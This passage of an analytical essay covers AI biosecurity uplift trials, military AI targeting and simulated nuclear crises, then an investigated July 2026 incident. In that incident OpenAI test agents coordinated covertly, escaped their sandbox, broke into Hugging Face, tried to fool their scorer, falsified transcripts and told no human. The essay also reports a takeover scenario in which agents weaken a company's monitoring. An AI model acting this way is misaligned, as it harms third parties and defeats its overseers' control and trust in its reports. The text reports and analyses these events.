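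However, the models also gave bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a study for RAND and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined participants' conversations and notebooks from the DNA assembly task. Participants had to pick the right pieces of DNA from a supplied collection before any hands-on work. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 AI users who requested materials as having chosen correctly. Only 12 completed the task, so about four in five appeared to have failed through lack of skill at the bench.

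Many of the 56 had requested several pieces, including the right ones, but then used the wrong ones. Only 29 of the 60 attempted an assembly that could have worked, so the success rate at the bench was as high as 41% (12 of 29), rather than 21% (12 of 56).

This weakens the case that a lack of hands-on skill was the main problem, but doesn't eliminate it. If all 60 had started with the right pieces and method and done as well as those 29, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who picked the right design may have been more capable overall. So perfect advice might have doubled the number of successes on this task, but more than half of the participants would still have failed. Producing the virus was a separate task with its own difficulties.

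### How long hands-on skill will protect people

The need for hands-on skill is a physical bottleneck that faster thinking does not remove. It limits both a person using a brilliant chatbot and an AI without a body. How much it protects the public depends on how many difficult steps an attack requires. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a novice must complete five steps and has a 50% chance of succeeding at each.

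- Without AI: 0.5⁵ = 3.1%.
- With AI that raises each chance to 60%: 0.6⁵ = 7.8%.

Modest help at each of five steps makes overall success two and a half times as likely. But if AI cannot help with a sixth step, where novices succeed 1% of the time, their overall chance of success cannot exceed 1%, however good the advice on the other five.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, doubt that real misuse contains such a step. Drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience at SecureBio, they argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only foundational skills, and that biosecurity professionals risk relying too much on inexperience as a barrier. The Active Site trial gives their view some support, since more than half of the people without AI learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard. Yet fewer than 7% of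 either group completed the core tasks, and participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one continuous process. However, a determined attacker could practise for longer than the trial's eight weeks.

AI coaching could weaken the barrier if models became good at watching an experiment and identifying what went wrong. This did not work especially well in 2025, when 60% of AI users uploaded images for analysis but those who uploaded more did no better at cell culture. AI companies are developing this ability for legitimate science. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 routine tasks that test how well AI interprets raw results, including ambiguous images and failed experiments. AI still has difficulty choosing what to do next. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, gave AI agents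 the records of 20 real laboratory decisions and asked for the next step. The best agents met about 41% of the criteria, although one-sentence hints showed that they often had the necessary knowledge.

Automated laboratories might let someone avoid the manual work. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test of how much of a laboratory workflow OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out alone, using harmless organisms in a simulation. A simulation leaves out spills, contamination and broken equipment, so success there would not show that manual skill is no longer needed. A misuser would also need access to a real automated laboratory. A company that owned one could check its customers and their orders, so protection would depend less on the attacker's lack of skill and more on how carefully the company checked.

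The need for hands-on skill doesn't stop people who already have it. *Anthropic report*, by the physician and journalist Gounder (2026), describes five cases of scientists using Claude for concerning biological research, which Anthropic blocked and disclosed in September. The cases do not establish that anyone intended to build a weapon, but they suggest that novices may be the wrong group to watch most closely. Anthropic assessed that Mythos 5 can probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on new biological weapons and "materially increase their chances of success". The published trials have tested experts mainly on written tasks, which don't test their laboratory skills.

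### What a null result implies for the next model

A null result can mean that AI doesn't help, or that the trial was too small to detect that it does. The Active Site researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. Because so few people did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from the internet group's 6.6% to about 12%.

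Someone might have thought before the trial that AI was equally likely to double the odds or have no effect. The trial would give a statistically non-significant result about 64% of the time if AI doubles the odds, and about 95% of the time if it has no effect. Learning only that the result was not significant should therefore lower that person's probability of a doubling from 50% to about 40% (0.64 ÷ (0.64 + 0.95)). The internet group's slightly better results should lower it somewhat further. This is real evidence against a doubling, but it is far from proof that AI is useless to a novice.

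The result is even weaker evidence about later models. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that misled participants in 2025, and cope better with badly worded questions. The 2025 result is therefore out of date where bad advice was the obstacle, though it may hold for longer where participants lacked manual skill. Anthropic found a positive result within two years of RAND's null one, but the studies differed in more than the model, since Anthropic had removed the safeguards.

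Trials struggle to keep up with this pace. Active Site's participants finished in August 2025, and the results came out in February 2026. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, by one of the trial's organisers, recommends repeating such trials every six months and says the main obstacle is a shortage of people to run them, rather than a shortage of money. It also calls for pilot trials with experts.

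Even a large effect in a trial could mean a smaller increase in the risk of an outbreak. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a future trial in which AI made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with only a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak, presumably because much of the risk comes from accidents and from people who don't need AI's help.

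### How AI companies changed their safeguards

Anthropic added classifiers when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, without waiting for the Active Site trial. These programs monitor conversations as they happen and block a narrow range of dangerous biological content. The company called this a precaution, since it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training to develop weapons. GovAI's post defends this timing, on the grounds that companies should build safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them.

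These early safeguards mostly targeted novices trying to recreate known weapons. In September 2026, according to the broadcaster WDBO, Anthropic said that its 2025 models had been far from able to meaningfully assist a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but that it could no longer be certain of this for its current models. By then it had widened its restrictions. Claude Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 that it released to the public in June, has additional classifiers covering advanced biological research. When they detect such a request, a less capable Claude model answers instead. Vetted researchers can apply for access to the model's full abilities.

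The safeguards inconvenience ordinary users. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi complained that a "(sometimes comically) broad range" of biology questions sends people to the weaker model. Anthropic has acknowledged that its detection is imprecise and said it prioritized wide coverage to launch sooner.

The safeguards have also had gaps. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one, and also reports that Anthropic rewrote one of its danger thresholds in 2026. The threshold had covered AI that could "significantly help" people develop new biological weapons, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts, a harder standard to meet. Anthropic had argued in April that the old wording, read literally, applied to many models that merely make scientists more productive. That is reasonable,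 but when a company redefines a threshold as its models approach it, outsiders have good reason to want a second opinion. In a review of the Mythos 5.1 assessment, the group MCNAIR asked Anthropic for larger human trials and independent risk assessments.

Safeguards of this kind work only while the model stays on the company's computers. People who download an open model can strip out its protections, and a thief who copied a closed one could do the same. Anthropic said in June that a sophisticated state making a determined attempt could have "a significant chance" of accessing Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards.

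## Armed forces that rely on AI in targeting and crises

Armed forces intend to harm only the enemy. When they kill the wrong people because they trusted a machine too much or because nobody checked its data, the cause is human error and neglect rather than misuse. War is therefore a good test of Newport's version of the claim about people, in which the main danger is carelessness.

### What armed forces use AI for

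The American military's main AI system for targeting is the Maven Smart System, made by Palantir. It combines intelligence from many sources, picks out possible targets in images and helps staff plan strikes. In February 2024, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, hit more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Its chief technology officer later said that Maven's algorithms had helped identify them. Airwars, which monitors civilian harm, calls this the first such public statement about individual American strikes. A Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) said that more than 100,000 personnel used Maven by September 2026.

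Officials have also confirmed that American forces used AI in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. The head of the Air Force's special operations command said that an AI tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" (Seck 2026, *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*). The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. An official at the agency that analyses satellite images for the Pentagon said that staff used to process fewer than 100 targets a day, then 1,000 with image recognition, and 5,000 once Maven included Anthropic's Claude (Steckler 2026, *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment think tank).

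Accounts of other uses come from press reports. Claude reportedly helped with the raid that captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, though nobody has said publicly what it did. Kane and Chaudhry write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026) that on the first day of the Iran campaign, Central Command used Claude, through Maven, to propose about 1,000 targets and rank them by importance. Defense One (2026) points out that Claude is only one part of Maven, so such reports don't show that a chatbot decided whom to bomb.

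The least certain claims concern Israel's war in Gaza. Press reports said that a system called Lavender had identified more than 37,000 targets and that officers sometimes approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. The Israeli army describes Lavender as a database that cross-references existing intelligence, according to Sharma in the Journal of Defence Studies. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, think the reports of approval within seconds were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the harm came more from deliberate policy than from blind trust in the system. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that outsiders cannot fully check any of this without access to the army's systems.

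In Ukraine, AI mostly helps guide drones towards targets that people have chosen. A drone with this guidance can continue to its target after jamming cuts the link to its pilot. Steckler cites an estimate that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%. Every system still needs at least one human pilot, and Ukraine trained more than 50,000 pilots in 2025. Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times said it leaves the final decision to strike to a person.

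### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the Iran war, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. At least 175 people died, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), although some later counts are closer to 150. At least 123 of the dead were children. Central Command declined to say whether AI had played a role.

In September, Bloomberg reported on an unpublished Pentagon inquiry. In *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, Erfan (2026) writes that the inquiry found flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. The headline is misleading because it mentions only AI, when most of these failures were human.

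The Chinese broadcaster CCTV, relaying American reports, gave more detail. The site had once been a military facility, but by 2018 commercial satellite images showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some staff at Central Command had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information about potential targets. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it.

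An earlier Semafor article, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reached a different conclusion. Former military leaders told Semafor that the compound had probably been on a target list the United States had compiled over decades, and that people would have reviewed it again in the day or two before the strike. They said the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, rather than fixed ones like this.

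The two accounts are compatible. People left an old entry on a list, and other people apparently assumed that software would catch such mistakes. Pentagon data from 2024 showed that Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects, compared with 84% for human analysts, but these figures have little bearing on Minab because in neither account did an AI mistake an image of the school for a barracks.

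It is hard to say how much the reliance on AI mattered compared with the other failures, because the public knows of the inquiry's findings only through leaks. In October the Pentagon was planning to withhold its report until after the November elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026).

The speed of the campaign may also have contributed. Suppose that a careful check of one target takes ten minutes.

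- 100 targets a day: about 17 hours of checking, or two people's work.
- 5,000 targets a day: about 833 hours, or more than 100 people's work.

American forces struck about 340 targets a day on average, so nobody needed to check all 5,000. But an armed force that produces targets faster without adding people to check them will check each one less carefully. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics gave a similar warning at a hearing in Washington in September.

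Faster targeting can also increase harm even when every target is lawful. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) observes that the law of war permits attacks on military targets but does not require them. Armies have often held back, partly because they could not find or strike everything. An AI that produces 50 targets a day, where people once found 100 a year, removes much of that restraint. Shereshevsky presents this as a theoretical argument and leaves open whether armies without AI would destroy less.

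*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined the early use of Maven in Somalia and found no evidence of the reduction in civilian deaths that advocates of AI targeting expect. Civilian harm rose after the military introduced Maven, but Maven may not have caused the increase, since the number of strikes and the rules for approving them may also have changed.

### Do soldiers trust machines too much?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it properly. It can lead someone to act on a wrong recommendation, or to overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice even when it is right.

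In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) measured automation bias with a simulated drone mission. In each round, 135 participants saw eight images in quick succession, each marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared unmarked, and the participant had to recall whether it had been marked as enemies or civilians. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile. The participants did not know that the robot's opinions were random.

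When the robot disagreed, participants changed their answer 58.3% of the time. Their accuracy fell from 72.1% before the robot's advice to 53.8% after it. If they had changed right and wrong answers equally often, accuracy would have fallen to about 46%, so they kept some judgment. Those who changed their minds had also been less confident initially. The researchers designed the task to make people uncertain and did not try to imitate real military procedures, so the 58.3% is not an estimate of how often officers defer to Maven.

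Studies of military personnel are more reassuring. Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile with advice from an AI or a human analyst. They compared the cadets with young, university-educated civilians from a nine-country survey analysed in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). On the easier aircraft, which participants could identify by eye, cadets who received wrong AI advice had an estimated 8.3% chance of following it, compared with 18.2% for the civilians. Training may explain the difference, but the cadets took the test in 2025 and the civilians in 2022, when fewer people had experience of AI.

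Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials. This figure is probably misleading because, judging by the number of trials, it appears to include cases where the cadet had already answered correctly and had no reason to change the answer.

An experiment with 2,015 Israeli military personnel found more aversion to AI than trust in it. The experiment used a replica of a real targeting system, according to its abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*. Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, says participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from AI, especially when many civilians were at risk. The difference disappeared when the information was more detailed.

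One possible explanation for the difference is that people defer to a machine when they cannot check its advice and feel unsure of their own judgment. Holbrook's participants could rely only on a fading memory, while the cadets could look again at the wings and tail. A targeting officer with a thousand files to review and little time may be more like Holbrook's participants.

The reassuring studies also leave out the kind of error reported at Minab, where staff expected a warning from Maven and did not get one, as opposed to following a wrong warning. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that the West Point experiment could not measure such errors, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice.

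### The false alarm of September 1983

The best-known case of a person overruling a military computer system happened just after midnight on 26 September 1983. Computers at a Soviet early-warning centre south of Moscow reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Relations between the two countries were very bad because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard less than four weeks earlier. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real.

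Petrov reported the warning as a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. He also knew that the satellite system was new and had faults, and ground radar showed nothing. He was right, because the satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off high clouds. He later said he had thought the odds that the attack was real were about even.

This shows the value of a person with independent evidence and the freedom to disagree. But Petrov's problem differed from a targeting officer's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a surprise nuclear attack on any given night was 1 in 100,000, and that the system raised a false alarm on 1 night in 1,000. False alarms would outnumber real ones by 100 to 1, so an officer would have good reason to doubt any alarm. If 99 of every 100 entries on a target list are sound, by contrast, an officer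 who checks them will rarely find anything wrong and will be tempted to stop checking. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more of these errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.

Petrov's story also cannot show how often people are right to overrule machines. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that reading. No one knows what would have happened if Petrov had reported an attack, either. He had no authority to launch missiles, and his superiors might have doubted the alarm too.

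### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Armed forces are also considering using AI to advise commanders, so researchers have tested how language models behave in a crisis. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public statement and a private action, which did not have to match. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one.

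| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each percentage is a share of the 14 times that model played a side, and each column also counts sides that took more extreme actions. Across all three models, 32 of 42 sides used at least tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once. Both of GPT-5.2's cases in the last column came from simulated accidents. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

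Payne summarizes two earlier studies with similar findings. Rivera and colleagues (2024) found that several models tended to escalate simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) found that models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China.

Several limitations make these games unreliable as forecasts. Payne's had no human players, so they cannot show whether people would have escalated less under the same rules. Every game also ended with a winner, even after nuclear strikes, which may have encouraged the models to treat nuclear weapons as a means of winning, whereas a real leader would have to live with the destruction. The models were also playing a role, newer ones have since replaced them, and a commander can ignore an AI's advice.

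GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time in games without a deadline and every time in games with one. This is the most useful finding, and it does not depend on the games being realistic. Payne cautions that the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, so the deadline may not be the whole explanation. Still, a military that had tested GPT-5.2 only in games without a deadline would have thought it restrained, and commanders who want advice in a crisis are usually short of time.

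### How far reliance has gone

Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, finds that the American military relies on AI heavily in targeting and much less elsewhere. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has called for an "AI-first" force, and CNAS's *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security's AI Era* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's internal AI platform has 1.7 million active users, over 42% of the defence workforce. That count may include people who only use a chatbot to summarize documents, so it doesn't measure how much the military relies on AI to fight.

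Steckler describes eight barriers to wider military use of AI: technical limits, military culture, bureaucracy, politics, weak manufacturing, testing, difficulty fitting new tools into existing units, and the need for human approval. In 2023 the Pentagon began a programme to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years, but it had delivered only hundreds by the deadline. During fighting with Yemen's Houthis in 2024, a warship captain postponed an AI-based software update because of uncertainty about using it in combat.

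A small drone cannot carry the computing power that the best models need, and American drone manufacturers depend on China for batteries and other parts. Software that runs in a command centre avoids most of these problems, which helps to explain why AI spread through targeting first.

Some of the barriers also protect people. Steckler wants to modernize testing and oversight rather than remove them, but in May 2025 the Pentagon cut the staff of its weapons-testing office by nearly 74%. A major war would lower most of the remaining barriers. Ukraine has cut the time to test and approve a new drone from one or two years to as little as two weeks. That makes sense for a cheap drone that soldiers can discard if it fails, but a targeting system approved that quickly could kill people before anyone noticed a fault.

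### Who is the source of the danger?

One way to assign responsibility for the Minab strike is to ask what would have prevented it. Updating the target list would have. Removing Maven probably would not have, if Semafor's sources are right that the site came from an older list, though a slower campaign might have given someone time to check the site again. A better AI system might also have prevented the strike if someone had connected it to the analyst's 2019 note.

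This evidence suggests that the danger came from people, mostly through decisions made long before the launch. Putting a person in charge of the final decision is therefore a weak remedy. Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* argues that last-minute human overrides are the least reliable way to correct a system's errors, because time is short and information is incomplete. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but Steckler notes that "appropriate" is largely subjective. Kahn and colleagues fault military leaders who write procedures telling officers to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants.

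Minab therefore supports Newport's view that carelessness is a serious danger now, but it gives less support to the idea that carelessness and misaligned AI are rival concerns. Officers too rushed to notice an outdated entry would probably also miss a recommendation that an AI had skewed towards a goal of its own. Such an AI would not need to seize weapons, because the officers would already be acting on its advice.

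## The July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to. Neither account of the Minab strike involves an AI pursuing something its users did not want, but this case does. Of the nine cases, it is the hardest to attribute to either people or AI.

Most of the facts come from two investigations published on 26 August. OpenAI published its own as a technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is by two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They examined about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work during six days at OpenAI. The company chose the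 dates they could study and could remove confidential details, but did not pay them.

### How the attack unfolded

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure hacking skill. In each task, an agent must break into software through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden code as proof. On 7 July OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone and without internet access. About 95% of the agents later involved in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public.

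On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task began leaving messages where other agents could find them. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined. By 13 July, about 1,200 had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on the improvised message board, where they assigned tasks and vetoed one another's plans. They reached the internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws in a software service that OpenAI let them use.

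On 10 July one agent found Hugging Face users' credentials that were already exposed online. Early the next morning it found a first way into Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of other agents dropped their projects to help. More than 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board took part, and the total reached about 700. They ran commands on 41 servers, gained administrator-level control of a group of machines and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report.

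The attack ended partly by luck. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, most of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same time. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process killed them, but don't know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion on its own, using AI to sort its security alerts. It announced the attack on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and reported it to law enforcement, without knowing whose agents were responsible. Its staff had tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The staff used an open model instead.

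OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July because of a separate test. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* explains that agents with no part in the Hugging Face attack had found keys left behind by the earlier agents and used them to take control of an OpenAI computing cluster. OpenAI investigated and discovered the Hugging Face attack on 20 July, nine days after the break-in. It told the public on 21 July.

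The damage was limited. The agents obtained some internal data and credentials, but Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets, and OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI shut down the research model and paused some training for two weeks. Delaware's Department of Justice later subpoenaed the company, according to Baker (2026) in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*.

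### What the agents were after

In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that the models had gone to Hugging Face to steal solutions to the test. The August findings complicate this account. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct code for any task. But they had also read the research paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the code. Most of their later work went into fooling that scorer.

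Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the reasons 100 agents had for joining the attack during its busiest hour. Of these agents, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60% and solutions for about 30%. In its August statement, OpenAI still described the search for solutions as a primary driver, so the two investigations differ somewhat in emphasis.

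The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version did not check how an agent had obtained the code, so the agents' attack on a real company did not raise their scores.

Some of the agents' behaviour went beyond trying to pass a test. Agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing, because the results might help the others. Agents also planted false entries in roughly 7% of the transcripts, apparently as small trials of a way to deceive the scorer. The investigators found only rare and weak signs that agents wanted to deceive people, but anyone checking the agents' work would have read the same falsified transcripts.

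Many agents noted in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. A few refused to join, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical". Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

The exact numbers make these findings look more certain than they are. The transcripts were too long for three people to read in six days, so Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They caught these agents making errors and worried that the agents' summaries were too charitable. The number of messages is probably about right, but the classification of motives is less reliable.

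### Would it have happened anyway?

Several things had to go wrong for the attack to happen. One way to separate them is to ask, for each one, whether the attack would have happened without it.

The choice of test mattered a great deal. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs are impossible to break into in the intended way, and no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

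The July attack probably would not have happened without impossible tasks. But something similar might have happened later, because developers also set impossible tasks by accident. On 8 May, during training, an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on links it could not open, and it tried to break through its restrictions to reach them. OpenAI says the scale of its training makes it difficult to ensure every task can be solved as intended.

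OpenAI had also switched off safeguards. Removing the filters that stop its public models from hacking was reasonable, as it was in the biology trials. But the agents also lacked the standing instructions and software that help keep OpenAI's products within bounds. In later experiments, adding these reduced the agents' tendency to attack surrounding systems more than 100-fold.

A hundredfold reduction would have left seven attackers instead of 700. Seven might still have been enough, because a single agent found both the credentials and the first way into Hugging Face, but that agent would probably not have been one of the seven. The safeguards would very likely have prevented an attack on this scale, and might have prevented the attack altogether.

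In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety contractor at OpenAI, says the test environment was never truly sealed off, because it could connect to a service for downloading software. Nuclear plants often physically disconnect critical systems from the internet. Doing the same for these tests would have made them slower and less convenient, but agents on disconnected machines could not have attacked Hugging Face.

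Supervision was another weakness. OpenAI already had programs that read its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI made it after learning what to look for. An alert would also have helped only if OpenAI's staff acted on it, and they had already missed several chances.

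| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and agents reaching the internet | The warning did not lead to an adequate response |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to agents that were using a message board during an ExploitGym test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Heavy use by agents crashed the software service, and staff found that someone had taken it over | Staff rebuilt the service, and testing resumed on 7 July |
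| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced an attack by unknown AI agents | OpenAI asked whether its own data was affected |

The July attack involved a fairly ordinary human failure. It would probably not have happened if staff had stopped the test on 27 June and worked out what the agents were doing. The leaders who handled the July outage did not understand the significance of the message board, although colleagues had seen one in use weeks earlier.

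Even with every human mistake in place, the agents would have harmed nobody if they had given up when they got stuck. Wijk and colleagues report that the instructions clearly told each agent to use only the specified flaw. Outsiders cannot check the wording because OpenAI's technical report omitted the exact prompt, as Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

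People also helped create this tendency. During training, some agents received rewards for cheating that OpenAI failed to catch, and this kind of cheating became more common as training went on. OpenAI also trained its models to work together through an official tool, and believes this habit spread to unofficial channels. Nobody wanted these results, and greater care might not have prevented them. Helen Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, wrote that the best scientists and engineers still don't know how to prevent such incidents.

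### Kaplan: a tool that finished its task

Jerry Kaplan, who teaches a course on AI's social and economic impact at Stanford, did not consider the attack rogue behaviour. In Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, he argued that computers have no goals apart from what people instruct them to do. OpenAI had disabled the safeguards and told its program to practise advanced hacking. Once free, the program "finished its assigned task and dutifully reported its results" rather than pursuing its own ends. Kaplan therefore held the people who direct such a system responsible for any harm it causes.

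Kaplan wrote the day after the news broke in July, about five weeks before the two investigations appeared. His point about the disabled safeguards has held up well, and OpenAI's later experiments strengthen it. The claim that the system dutifully reported its results has not held up. No agent told a person about the attack, many worked on ways to disguise their cheating, and most of those on the message board probably stopped before they could submit anything. Their task also excluded the methods they used.

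His central claim, that the system had no goals of its own, is partly right. Nearly everything the agents did stemmed from trying to pass the test, and there is little sign that they wanted freedom or survival. Some agreed to wreck their own runs to help others, unlike the self-preserving machines of science fiction. But some agents also stopped working on their own tasks and gathered access and passwords that might be useful to the group. OpenAI had not given them the goal of helping one another, and had meant to keep them apart.

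Kaplan could reply that the whole attack on Hugging Face was a bug, because he calls any departure from the user's intentions a "bug" and distinguishes it from a goal. The attack was also misalignment in the usual sense, so much of this disagreement is about words.

Newport defends a similar view in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, written after the August findings. He warns against treating the agents' written reasoning as evidence of their motives. Research has found that models sometimes write plausible reasons unrelated to how they reached an answer, and they may also imitate stories about rebellious AI from their training data. He blames OpenAI for building an unreliable system and letting it run unsupervised.

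The warning about written reasoning makes the classification of motives less reliable and gives some reason to doubt that the agents felt any loyalty to one another. It gives much less reason to dismiss the messages, the break-in and the false entries, because those are actions, whatever produced them. Newport first described the swarm as a standard technique in which one program hands parts of its work to others. On 1 September he added a correction explaining that OpenAI had launched many hundreds of independent agents.

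### Cotra: more than halfway to a takeover

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, reached a far more alarming conclusion in an essay giving her personal view. The cases of AI cheating publicly known six months earlier typically involved a single agent that edited a test or looked at a forbidden answer file. Compared with those cases, she wrote, the July attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

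She expected that by about the end of February 2027, the most advanced agents would probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. Another jump in cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness like the last one might give them a motive. The hidden agents could then weaken the company's monitoring and recruit each new model, while the company handed over more of its work to AI. Eventually they might control the company, and governments and armed forces might depend on its systems. Many critics dispute the assumption behind this last step, that control of computers can become physical power.

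Cotra's "50%" expresses how far along a path the attack felt to her, rather than a probability, and nobody has an agreed way to measure that path. Her starting point may also be too low, because it includes only cases the public knew about. An OpenAI employee told Booth that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company. If so, the apparent jump in six months came partly from outsiders hearing about more incidents.

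Her scenario also needs agents that deceive people, but the agents in this attack mostly tried to fool an automated scorer. They wrote about their plans so openly that a monitoring program could probably have caught them. Cotra accepts that they were not trying very hard to hide from people, but she thinks they could easily have hidden if that had been their aim, and fears that the next group will leave fewer traces. The investigation gives her view some support, since the agents did falsify transcripts that people relied on. But planting obvious test entries is considerably easier than deceiving a company that is looking for deception.

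Cotra's estimate of the distance to a takeover is little more than a guess, but the behaviour that worries her has appeared repeatedly. In its technical report, OpenAI attributes the attack to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", yet agents had built message boards and escaped their restrictions during training in May and June, and they did so again in July, after OpenAI had rebuilt the service. The agents that took over OpenAI's own cluster on 19 July ran on a different model.

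### One event, two sources of danger

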